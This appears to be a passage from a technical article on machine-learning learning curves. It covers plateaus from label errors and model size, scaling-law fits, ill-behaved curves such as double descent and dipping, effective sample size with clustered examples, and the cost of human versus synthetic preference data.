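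SANDWiCH's decline also shows the limits of the formula, which assumes that label errors are unpredictable. A model can learn an annotator's habits and get credit for repeating them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, the classic image-recognition benchmark, from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Random errors at that rate would lower measured accuracy by around ten points. The new labels raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but those of general multimodal language models by 5–6%. The new scoring also helps both groups by accepting any of an image's valid labels. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the models trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling habits from the training images.

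To find out whether test labels cause a plateau, a project can give the items its model was marked wrong on to new annotators who see neither the model's answer nor the old label. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes expert audits of six benchmarks, in which benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the audited error cases. The project should also audit a random sample of the items marked right, since an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. Correcting a test set takes little work compared with growing a training set, because a model that scores 86% on 1,000 items leaves only 140 disagreements to check.

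### Wrong labels in the training set

Random mistakes in training labels mostly stretch the learning curve to the right, so adding more labels still improves accuracy, though slowly. If annotators randomly flip each two-class label with probability r, and r is below one half, the majority label for any kind of input stays the same, and a flexible learner can still find it with enough examples. The learner needs more examples as r rises. A majority vote among five labelled copies of the same input is right 94% of the time when r = 20%, but only 68% of the time when r = 40%.

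Systematic labelling mistakes lower the asymptote. Suppose annotators never mark legitimate email as spam but miss 40% of the spam. If 80% of messages of a certain kind are spam, only 48% of them will be labelled "spam" in the training set, so a learner that follows the majority label will let them all through. A million more labels from the same annotators would make the learner more confident in its wrong answer. If the same annotators also labelled the test set, the error would not show up in the test score.

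A good way to detect this cause is to correct part of the training set and retrain the same model at the same n. Philippov and colleagues did this on a large scale, using a frontier language model to relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, the corpus used to train the classic word-sense systems. They then retrained three of those systems without changing their design. All three gained several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched, which closed about half of their ten-point gap to the best language models. So part of a decade-old plateau came from the training labels, and more annotation in the same style would not have removed that part.

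### A model that is too small

A network with few weights can store only so much, and its curve levels off when it has used up that capacity. The best-known formula for this comes from language models, which train on unlabelled text. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 of them and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss on new text, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and A here does not stand for accuracy. As D grows, the last term approaches zero, but the loss of a model of fixed size does not fall below E + A/N^α.

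The DeepMind team's constants gave L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the fit was off. The original optimiser had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Rounding the constants in the published text had made matters worse. The corrected fit is

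L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with a billion weights, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, so the second term is 0.36 and the floor is 2.17. A model with ten billion weights has a floor of 1.98.

| Training text | Loss, 1 billion weights | Loss, 10 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.26 | 2.06 |
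| Unlimited | 2.17 | 1.98 |

With 100 billion tokens, the larger model already reaches the loss that the smaller one could only approach with unlimited text.

The existence of a floor is much more certain than its height. With the original constants, the floor of the smaller model is 2.05 instead of 2.17. Yet the two formulas' predictions for this model differ by only 0.002 at 10 billion tokens and 0.017 at 100 billion, so both fit the measured range about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studied this problem on four published sets of training runs. It searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard ones, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest computation in the data. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

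The form of the equation is also open to doubt. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a separate curve for each model size, E_N + B·D^(−β_N), matched the data much better than the joint formula, with exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that couples model size and data, and on one collection of runs it more than halved the error when extrapolating to more data. The fit can also depend on how the weights are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), adding or subtracting a constant from the count moved α from 0.20 to 0.48, though β barely changed. A project can still safely conclude that a bigger model would have a lower floor, but the published constants are not reliable to two decimal places.

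If a model's errors on training and test data are nearly equal and both too high, the model is too small to fit even the examples it has, and more examples will hardly help. The surest check is to train a larger model on the same labelled data. When Hestness and colleagues did this for speech recognition, a network with 87 million weights stayed close to the power law at training set sizes where their small networks had levelled off.

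For most annotation projects, the corresponding remedy is a larger or better pretrained model, which has already learned from a lot of other data. Word sense disambiguation shows how much this can raise a plateau. On the 2022 labels, the best specialised system without relabelled training data scores 86.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 92.1% when given written instructions and a list of candidate senses. On the 2026 labels, scores range from 64.0% for the small Phi 4 Mini to 93.4% for Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, and 95.6% for GPT-5.5.

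Language models may have seen the old public test during pretraining. But on about 190 items, GPT-5.5 gave the word sense that the lexicographers later chose instead of the published label. A model that had memorised the published labels would have repeated them.

Small models benefit as well. Philippov and colleagues built Glite LENS, a modern network of 298 million weights that trains only on the relabelled SemCor corpus. It scores 87.4% on the 2022 labels, compared with 79.3% for BEM, an older system of similar design. The better labels and the newer network contributed about equally to the improvement.

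### Settings chosen for a smaller training set

Some plateaus come from hyperparameters that an engineer tuned once on little data and never revisited. For example, the k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k most similar training examples, and a small k is often best when examples are scarce. In a region where a random 10% of cases belong to one class and the rest to another, the best predictor errs 10% of the time. With unlimited data and k = 1, the rule copies the label of a single neighbour and errs 18% of the time, because it is wrong when either the neighbour or the new case, but not both, is in the minority class. With k = 5, the error falls to 10.7%. An engineer who keeps k = 1 will see the curve flatten at 18% and could mistake this for irreducible error.

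Neural networks have the same problem with batch size, the number of examples per update, and learning rate, the size of each update. In the experiments by Hestness and colleagues, word-based language models drifted away from the power law at about 10% of a billion-word collection of text, and character-based ones at about 2%. When the researchers saw this drift, they searched the settings again, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Small training sets often needed smaller batches.

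Retuning at only the two largest sizes can test this. If the score rises at the larger size but not at the smaller one, the old settings caused the bend. This takes computer time but no new labels, so it makes sense to try it before ordering more annotation.

### A score with no room left

Finally, a learning curve can flatten because the test, as scored, is too easy. With merged word senses, the top three language models score 98.6% or 98.7%, so even a perfect system would score less than two points higher. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* finds that scores on the leading physics benchmarks are also close to the maximum once experts remove faulty items and grading errors, and calls for new, harder, carefully verified tasks.

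A learning curve can also flatten because the score is too coarse. Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. If more training data raises a model's probability for the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy stays the same, although the logarithmic loss on that item drops from 0.51 to 0.11. This improvement is useful to a support desk that sends uncertain messages to a human.

A learning curve can flatten because of how performance is measured. The sign is that different models score close together near the top of the scale, or that accuracy is flat while the loss on the same test items still falls. Harder items restore the room for improvement in the first case, and a finer score does so in the second. But if the application only uses the top answer, a flat accuracy is a plateau that matters, even if the loss is still falling.

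### Flat for now

All six causes explain a curve that has finished climbing, but a flat curve may not have started to climb. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that flat measurements alone cannot show whether nearly all the excess error in the power law is gone or the model is still close to its starting performance, with a sharp improvement ahead.

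The image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues needed about 25 images per category to do better than guessing, or about 25,000 images for 1,000 categories. A team that labelled 5,000, 10,000 and then 20,000 images would have seen a flat learning curve and might have given up just before the error began to fall as a power law.

A curve that is flat at the error rate of pure guessing has probably not started to improve. A flat stretch halfway down is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the common patterns and need much more data to learn the next ones, or it may have reached its limit.

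Lee and colleagues trained a network on artificial curves, some with sudden drops and temporary rises, to predict a range of possible continuations instead of a single line. But when the visible part of an artificial curve is falling, they never place another break after it, because they consider such breaks too hard to predict from the data. Their method therefore allows for curves that start falling late, but assumes that a curve that has begun to settle will keep settling.

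## When more data makes a model worse, or suddenly better

A learning curve that follows a power law always improves with more data, and each new label helps less than the one before. Researchers call a curve with both properties well-behaved. On an ill-behaved curve, performance gets worse at some point as the training set grows, or the gains don't shrink steadily. A learning curve averages over random draws of the training set, so a worsening curve isn't just the result of one unlucky run.

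### Peaking

In peaking, the error falls, climbs to a maximum and falls again as the training set grows. Researchers first saw this in 1989 in a linear classifier. Many now call it double descent, a name that also covers a similar peak in plots of error against model size. In linear models, the peak usually occurs where the training-set size n matches the number of input variables d.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why. Each example has d independent random inputs, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to recover the weights, whose squares add up to 1. If n is below d, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training labels exactly, and training from zero finds the smallest one. If n is above d, no set fits every label, and the learner minimises the total squared error. For large d, the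 excess error is about

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) if n < d, and

σ²·d/(n − d) if n > d.

The term 1 − n/d represents what the learner has yet to discover about the true weights, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The terms with σ² come from fitting noise, and they grow sharply as n approaches d.

If d = 1,000 and the learner already has 999 examples, each example can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The 999 arrows cover every direction but one. The next arrow has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 1 of that lies in the missing direction. To reproduce the new label exactly, noise included, the learner has to add a large weight in that direction. With 500 examples, about half of a new arrow's squared length would lie in unused directions, so a small adjustment would be enough. Well beyond 1,000 examples, the learner can no longer fit all the noise, and the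 noise averages out.

The table uses d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. The last column is for ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the penalty set to the best value for this problem.

| n | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

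Without a penalty, the model trained on 990 examples is no better than one with no data, which would always predict zero and have an excess error of 1. The unpenalized model's error doesn't return to its 900-example level until about 1,053 examples. The error starts rising at n = d·(1 − σ), so the rise begins earlier when labels are noisier, at 500 examples for σ = 0.5. There is no peak if the labels have no noise.

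*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives confidence intervals for the error of such models, and these confirm that, under certain assumptions, a larger training set can be worse. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that the best penalty removes the peak for inputs of this kind. But the best penalty depends on the noise, which a team doesn't know in advance, so it has to tune the penalty at each training set size.

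### Dipping

A dipping curve gets worse and never recovers, even with unlimited data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes a one-dimensional example by Loog and Duin, in which several common linear classifiers can find the best cut-off from a small sample but settle on a worse one as the data grow. A similar example has four equally common input values, with −10 and 1 in class B and −1 and 10 in class A.

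The learner averages the positions of each class's training examples and assigns a new case to the class with the nearer average, which puts a single cut-off halfway between the two averages. The lowest error any single cut-off can reach is 25%. A cut-off between 1 and 10, with A above it, reaches this by misclassifying only A's cases at −1, and one between −10 and −1 does equally well. With plenty of data, the averages are 4.5 for A and −4.5 for B, so the cut-off is 0. The learner then misclassifies both A's cases at −1 and B's cases at 1, for an error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

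A small sample does better because its averages are imprecise. With one example per class, four training sets are equally likely. If A's example is at 10 and B's at 1, the cut-off is 5.5 and the error 25%. If they are at −1 and −10, the cut-off is −5.5 and the error is again 25%. The other two sets give a cut-off of 0 and an error of 50%, so the expected error is 37.5%.

| Examples per class | Expected error |
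|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 43.3% |
| 50 | 48.6% |
| 100 | 49.8% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

The curve is jagged between these sizes because small samples allow only a few possible averages, but it rises overall after five examples.

Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, name two conditions that dipping requires. The model must be unable to express the best rule, and the learner must optimise something other than the score used to judge it. Both hold here, since no single cut-off separates the classes and the learner uses distances instead of counting mistakes. If it chose the cut-off with the fewest training mistakes, its error would approach 25%. A nearest-neighbour rule would make no mistakes once it had seen all four values. The second condition is very common in practice because the error rate is hard to minimise directly, so most classifiers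 are trained on a smoother loss.

More data can hurt even a learner that optimises the score it is judged on. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) constructs problems on which such learners get worse, at small or large training set sizes, before they recover.

### Phase transitions

In a phase transition, the error stays flat for a while and then drops abruptly. Viering and Loog built an example with 100 inputs. The first 99 are pure noise, and the last is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. They fitted the same kind of linear model as in the peaking example to labels of +1 and −1.

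A weight of 100 on the last input and zero on the others classifies every case perfectly. With fewer than 100 examples, however, the learner can also reproduce the training labels with much smaller weights by using chance patterns in the noise. It chooses the smaller weights, so its accuracy on new cases is close to 50%. At 100 examples, the perfect rule is the only exact fit left, and the error drops to zero.

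Theorists have found similar jumps in simple neural networks whose weights can take only two values. They expect real transitions to be more gradual, because the sharpest results assume unlimited data and dimensions. Cagnetta and colleagues' networks also improved abruptly when all the rules of the artificial grammar were equally common.

Researchers also use the term "phase transition" for training curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only does well on new ones much later in training. The paper argues that "phase transition" is a useful term only if some measurable statistic separates the states before and after the jump. Grokking happens on a fixed training set, so it is a reason to train for longer before buying more labels.

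### How common ill-behaved curves are

In 2022, Mohr, Viering and others released LCDB 1.0, a database of learning curves for tabular data, and concluded that the large majority were "largely, well-behaved". *Delegated Classification* (2023) reports that the database's training sets ranged from 16 to 32,768 examples, with 5 to 125 repeats at each size. Yan and colleagues later built LCDB 1.1, which covers 265 data sets and 32 learning methods and took 800,000 processor hours, and reached a less reassuring conclusion.

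The LCDB 1.1 paper criticises the earlier analysis for comparing only neighbouring training-set sizes. If the error rises by 0.1 points at each of 20 steps, no single step stands out, but the total rise is two points. The earlier check for shrinking gains also treated the sizes as evenly spaced, although they grew by a constant factor. Under that check, an error that falls from 90% at 100 examples to 82% at 200 and 67% at 400 seems to fall faster as data is added, although the gain per label is shrinking. Each size in the earlier analysis was also about 41% larger than the last. In LCDB 1.1 the step is about 9%, so narrow peaks are harder to miss.

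For every curve, the new analysis finds the largest rise in error between any two training set sizes. A paired t-test compares the errors at those sizes across the 25 repeats. Searching many pairs makes a chance finding likely, so the analysis divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 46 sizes, from 16 to 790 examples, has 1,035 pairs, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below about 0.00005. A similar test on sets of three sizes checks for gains that don't shrink as the training set grows.

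The published version of the study, which added four newer models, found that 14.9% of curves were significantly ill-behaved on 72 carefully chosen data sets, and 15.4% on all 265. The first version found about 14%. The same tests found 8.1% in LCDB 1.0. On the 72 data sets, the error rose somewhere on 9.9% of the curves, 5.0% peaked and 6.1% dipped. The tests could produce up to 5% false alarms, so the figure for peaking alone is weak evidence. But the tests are also strict, and a slightly less conservative correction raised the overall share to 19%.

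The differences between models are much larger than the differences between databases.

| Model | Ill-behaved curves | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | |
| CatBoost (many small trees) | 1.5% | |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained network) | 1.5% | |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 5.3% | |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | Peaking |
| Standard neural network | 27.9% | Peaks and sudden drops |
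| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | Peaking near n = d |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 58.1% | Dipping |
| TabNet (neural network) | 74.3% | Sudden drops at small n |

Some of this is an artefact of the software. The standard neural network's peaks lined up at the same few training set sizes on many data sets, because at those sizes the last batch of each epoch held only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 201 leaves a last batch of one. For linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the 1989 classifier, the count is probably too low, because about 15% of the 72 data sets have fewer than 16 inputs, and a peak at n = d would fall below the smallest training set size.

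Rescaling the inputs to a common range is standard practice, so Yan and colleagues tested whether it would fix the problem. Among the older models on the 72 data sets, the share of ill-behaved curves fell from 14.3% to 13.5% when they scaled every input to a fixed range. It fell to 11.2% when they gave every input the same mean and spread, although two of the models could not run on such data. The effect varied greatly by model. On all 265 data sets, scaling to a fixed range cut the ridge classifier's share from 17% to 4%, probably because its fixed penalty has more effect on small inputs. It raised the share from 8% to 22% for the nearest-centroid classifier, which works like the learner in the dipping example. The share for linear discriminant analysis did not change, since rescaling cancels out in its formula.

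### What goes wrong in fitting and choosing models

Ill-behaved curves are harder to fit. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law, its typical squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that worsened somewhere as on curves that did not. Another formula with four constants could follow a sudden drop, but none of the three formulas they tried could follow a peak or a dip, because they never turn upwards.

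Learning curves that cross cause a different problem, even when each curve is well-behaved. Teams often compare models by successive halving, in which they train every candidate on a little data, drop the worst, increase the training set and repeat. Yan and colleagues ran this procedure on five models whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always found the best model or the runner-up. In the second, when it started with 16 examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases. Starting with 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups. The best model on a few dozen labels may therefore not be the best on a few thousand.

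### Deep networks and fine-tuned language models

LCDB 1.1 found mixed results for recent networks. TabPFN v2 and RealMLP behaved well, though some of the data sets were also used to design them, and TabPFN v2 ran on only 210 of the 265. TabNet had the worst record of all, mostly because of sudden improvements. Its error rose significantly on only 17% of curves. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit large data sets, where it does perform well. They did not tune any model's settings at each training-set size, so they don't know how many curves would remain ill-behaved after tuning.

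Nakkiran and others reported in 2019 that more data can also hurt deep networks used for other tasks. Loog and Viering add that a nonlinear model's error can peak twice, once when the number of training examples equals the number of input features and again when it equals the number of parameters.

Learning curves for fine-tuning often look smoother. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) trained DeBERTa, a language model, on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its examples, and the score levelled off from about 2,000 examples. Khan and Misri's accuracy rose with each reported increase in size, but their network has so many weights that any peak in error where the number of examples matches the number of parameters would lie far beyond the sizes they tested. Neither study tested sizes close enough together to rule out a narrow peak. Performance has also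 fallen with more data in some language-model projects, including one that used human preference data, where it later recovered, and a study of emails.

A common shortcut is to skip fine-tuning, use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and train a linear classifier on those lists. If each list has 1,024 numbers, then d = 1,024, and an unpenalised least-squares classifier would reach the peak, where it is most unstable, with about 1,000 labels, a common size for a pilot.

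Pretrained models can also get worse with more data because they start out well. Loog and Viering illustrate this with a fair coin. A learner that starts by giving heads and tails equal chances is already right, and its expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. After one flip, Bayes' rule moves its estimate of the chance of heads to one third or two thirds, and the loss rises to 0.752. Many more flips bring it back down. A pretrained model that is already good at a task could likewise lose some accuracy after training on its first few labels, though the coin learner is much simpler than a language model.

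### Remedies

The most general remedy is to keep the old model until a new one proves better. Loog and Viering describe a wrapper that does this for any classifier. After each increase in n, it compares the new model with the best earlier one on a separate labelled validation set, and switches only if the new model is significantly better. With high probability, the error rate then never rises. However, the wrapper needs extra labelled data for validation, and it learns more slowly because it also rejects real improvements that the validation set is too small to confirm.

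Later methods need no separate validation data if the set of candidate models is not too complex. In 2022, Bousquet, Daniely and others gave a transformation that makes a learner monotone, meaning that its average error rate never rises as the training set grows. Every set of classifiers that is learnable in the standard theoretical sense therefore has a monotone learner.

These methods prevent extra labels from doing harm but don't make them useful. In the peaking example, a wrapper would keep the 900-example model until about 1,053 examples or later, while with a well-chosen penalty the same labels would steadily improve the model. Researchers have also removed peaks by adding inputs of pure noise, which moves d away from n. For dipping, the lasting remedy is a more flexible model or a training loss closer to the score that matters. Experiments in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk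 Monotonicity* show that regularisation can make some non-monotone curves worse.

### Do most curves improve smoothly anyway?

LCDB 1.1 shows that ill-behaved curves occur on real data, and on almost all of its data sets, although Loog and Viering report that many practitioners dismiss them as a curiosity of artificial problems. The practitioners are partly right, since about 85% of the curves in LCDB 1.1 passed its tests. The curves of CatBoost, a strong default for tabular data, almost always did. Some of the curves that failed still kept improving, but unevenly. A team that picks a suitable model and tunes it will probably see its score rise as it adds data.

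Maximum likelihood estimation, a classical method, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) presents proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that every additional example improves this method's fit on average, and by less each time, for data from several standard distributions, including the normal distribution. When only the variance of a normal distribution is unknown, the expected error is 0.82 after three observations, 0.36 after four and 0.23 after five.

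These proofs assume that the data come from the family of distributions that the method is fitting. Few annotation projects can assume this, and dipping occurs only when the assumption is false. For normal data in d dimensions with an unknown covariance, the expected error is also infinite up to n = d + 1, so the guarantee starts only beyond the training-set sizes where a linear model's error peaks.

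Knowing that most curves are smooth also helps little in judging a particular curve from its first few points. A pilot that ends at 900 examples in the peaking example, or at 99 in the phase-transition example, gives no warning of what comes next. Novikov lists extrapolation from the beginning of a non-monotone curve among the open problems, and notes that even a curve that improves as a power law can change its exponent beyond a certain size. Teams can still check the sizes where trouble is most likely, which for a linear model means training at several sizes on both sides of n = d and retuning the penalty at each.

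## What counts as one more example

Every curve so far has had the number of labelled examples, n, on its horizontal axis. A learning curve is defined for examples drawn independently from one source, so each counts as much as any other. In practice, examples often come in groups of similar items, such as paraphrases of one sentence or recordings from one kitchen. A team can also plot performance against the number of original sentences or kitchens, or against the money spent on the examples. The same model can have a flat curve on one of these axes and a rising curve on another.

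### Effective sample size

Medical researchers ran into this problem in trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. Patients at the same clinic tend to be alike, so 1,000 patients from ten clinics provide less information than 1,000 patients from 1,000 clinics. The usual measure of likeness is the intra-cluster correlation, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines as

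r = b / (b + w),

where b is the variance between clusters and w the variance within them. (This b has nothing to do with the b in the power law.) If members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers, r is 0. If they are identical, r is 1.

Suppose n examples come in clusters of m, and a team measures something on each, such as whether a model gets it right. Let σ² be the variance of this quantity. Two examples from the same cluster have correlation r, and examples from different clusters are independent. The sum over one cluster then has variance m·σ²·(1 + (m − 1)r), and the average over all n examples has variance (σ²/n)·(1 + (m − 1)r). An average over k independent examples has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

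k = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The table applies this to 100 clusters that grow in size.

| Examples per cluster | n | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 | 200 |

The effective size never exceeds the number of clusters divided by r, however many examples each cluster contributes. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all members of a cluster are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

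The formula is exact for the precision of an average, such as a test score. It is only a rough guide for training data, because a model learns more than an average, but it shows how redundancy can produce a false plateau. For the example curve V(n) = 0.90 − 0.8·n^(−0.4), suppose that clustered examples improve a model as much as their effective number of independent examples would. With r = 0.5, the model scores 0.800 after 1,000 examples and 0.804 after 100,000, so it seems to have reached a plateau. Adding 100 new clusters of ten examples to the first 1,000 would raise the score to 0.824.

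### A million rows from 165 sentences

A project in Rwanda met its data requirement almost entirely with redundant examples. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a classifier that reads patients' messages in Kinyarwanda and marks them as critical, urgent or routine. The specification required at least one million unique examples, and a program generated them in 130 seconds by wrapping stock sentences about symptoms in varying greetings, time expressions, remarks and closing lines. One sentence about a fever with a rash produced 446 rows of the test data, all labelled urgent.

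The same specification also set nine quality gates, and the corpus failed at least four of them. One gate requires 3,000 distinct sentences per language, but the generator had only 165. Another allows at most 50 rows per sentence. The project would need 2,835 more sentences to pass the first gate, and 19,835 more to reach a million rows without breaking the second. If each sentence takes two to three minutes, as Bayizere assumes, clinicians would need 660 to 990 hours to write those 19,835 sentences. The million-row requirement set a minimum only for rows, which the program writes at about 7,700 per second, and not for the sentences, which take skilled work.

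Redundancy of this kind would also distort a learning curve. If every sentence supplies an equal share of the rows, a random draw of 1,000 rows contains, on average, 164.6 of the 165 sentences. A curve measured on random subsets of rows would probably flatten soon after that, and it would not measure the value of a 166th sentence. To measure that, a team has to draw random subsets of sentences, train on their rows, and test on sentences the model has never seen.

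The test data had the same problem. The set that Bayizere used for reporting has 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences, or about 1,994 rows per sentence. If the correlation r between rows from the same sentence is 1, the effective size is nine, and if r is 0.5, it is 18. Nobody has measured r for these data, but it would have to be tiny for the set to be equivalent to thousands of independent messages. At 86% accuracy, 17,942 independent rows would give a 95% margin of error of half a percentage point either way, while 18 would give about 16 points.

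Even these effective sizes are too high, because one sentence supplies half of the rows. For clusters of unequal size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. That is at least 5,050 here, so the effective size is at most 3.6 for r = 1 and 7.1 for r = 0.5. Bayizere calculates that confirming that a model with a true accuracy of 86% is more than 82% accurate would take 710 independent sentences. The project's own evaluation program counts sentences instead of rows, and it does not report any score on this set.

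The case is evidence about how to count examples, but it gives little evidence about how much data a medical classifier needs. The threshold of 3,000 sentences comes from the specification, no experiment shows that it is enough, and no clinician has checked the labels. Bayizere also limits the argument to frames that only decorate a sentence. If the frames changed its grammar or content, or if the task were to recognise a writer's style, the extra rows would carry new information.

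Writing every sentence by hand doesn't guarantee variety either. For English, French and Swahili, the project's sentences came from a list of 2,400 cues that contained 100 repeats. When a cue was repeated, the author wrote the same sentence about 96% of the time.

### What a dollar buys

When examples differ greatly in price, score per dollar may matter more than score per example to a project with a fixed budget. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of preference data, in which each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. In one kind, the preferences came from people, and in the other, a language model with 8 billion weights wrote the prompts and answers and a second model chose the better answer. The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, first to imitate the preferred answers and then to favour them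 over the rejected ones.

A human example cost an estimated $1.30. A synthetic one cost 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. So $1,000 bought 769 human examples, or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness, or about 51,500 for summarisation. The score was the win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

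Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, one model's win rate dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 budget. Models trained on the best human helpfulness data stayed close to their starting level up to $1,000 and became competitive only at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples. At that budget, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result. On summarisation, none of the three did. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

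The model Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise fairly well before this training, and a little human data made it worse.

| Human examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

This curve from a fine-tuned language model is ill-behaved, and a pilot of 230 examples would have suggested that human summaries only do harm. Banerjee and colleagues think that a small training set may have damaged the model's existing skill, and that improving it took more data. The other two models could barely summarise at the start, and their win rates did not drop this way.

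The price of human data is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues tried only prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per example, far above the $0.10 to $0.70 in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. At $0.10, 10,000 examples would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and human data would be much more attractive for helpfulness. A lower price would not reverse the result for summarisation, because even the largest human data sets gave lower win rates than the best synthetic ones.

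The early plateau may also be specific to this synthetic data. One 8-billion-weight generator produced every synthetic example. It tended to fall back on a few templates, and cleaning and filtering removed roughly half of its raw output. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the data, so a stronger generator, which they did not test, might raise the plateau or reach it sooner.

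The win rate also depends on the AI judge. On 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators, both from the research team, 66% to 78% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The judge therefore seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the sample is small. If AI models tend to rate the same style highly, an AI judge would also favour models trained on AI-written answers.

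Human data is no more uniform than synthetic data. One popular collection infers preferences from Reddit scores, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Training on it left all three models less helpful than when they started, even after the researchers restricted the topics and filtered by score. A budget curve for one human source can therefore be a poor guide to another. With a total budget of $13,000, 95% to 99% of it spent on human data, mixtures of human and synthetic data almost always did worse than the better of the two alone.

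### More labels or more items

A labeling budget can cover one label on each of many items or several labels on each of a few. Labels on the same item form a cluster, so the effective-size formula gives a first estimate of the trade-off. For estimating an average, three labels on each of 1,000 items are worth 1,500 independent labels if r = 0.5.

Most of the evidence favours labelling new examples over adding labels to existing ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that labelling many examples once works better than labelling a few several times, if annotators are good enough and unlabelled examples are cheap. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested the trade-off on search engines, which learn from queries paired with relevant passages. With the total number of labels fixed, ranking was best when every query had one relevant passage,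 and it got progressively worse when half the queries had two, a third had three or a quarter had four.

The pattern also holds for predicting how a panel of annotators will judge an item when some of their votes are already known. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the first additional vote on an item lowered the prediction loss by 0.583 on one data set, and the second lowered it by another 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. According to the paper, this is not a universal rule.

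Several labels per item are more useful when the model has to learn how much people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people who judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a network on the share of annotators who chose each answer, estimated from 3 to 100 annotators per item, and compared it with one trained only on the majority answer.

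The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of annotators who chose each answer. The entropy correlation measures whether the model is least certain about the items people disagree on most. The table shows how much of the total improvement, from using the majority answer to using all 100 annotators, came with each number of annotators.

| Annotators per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
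|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
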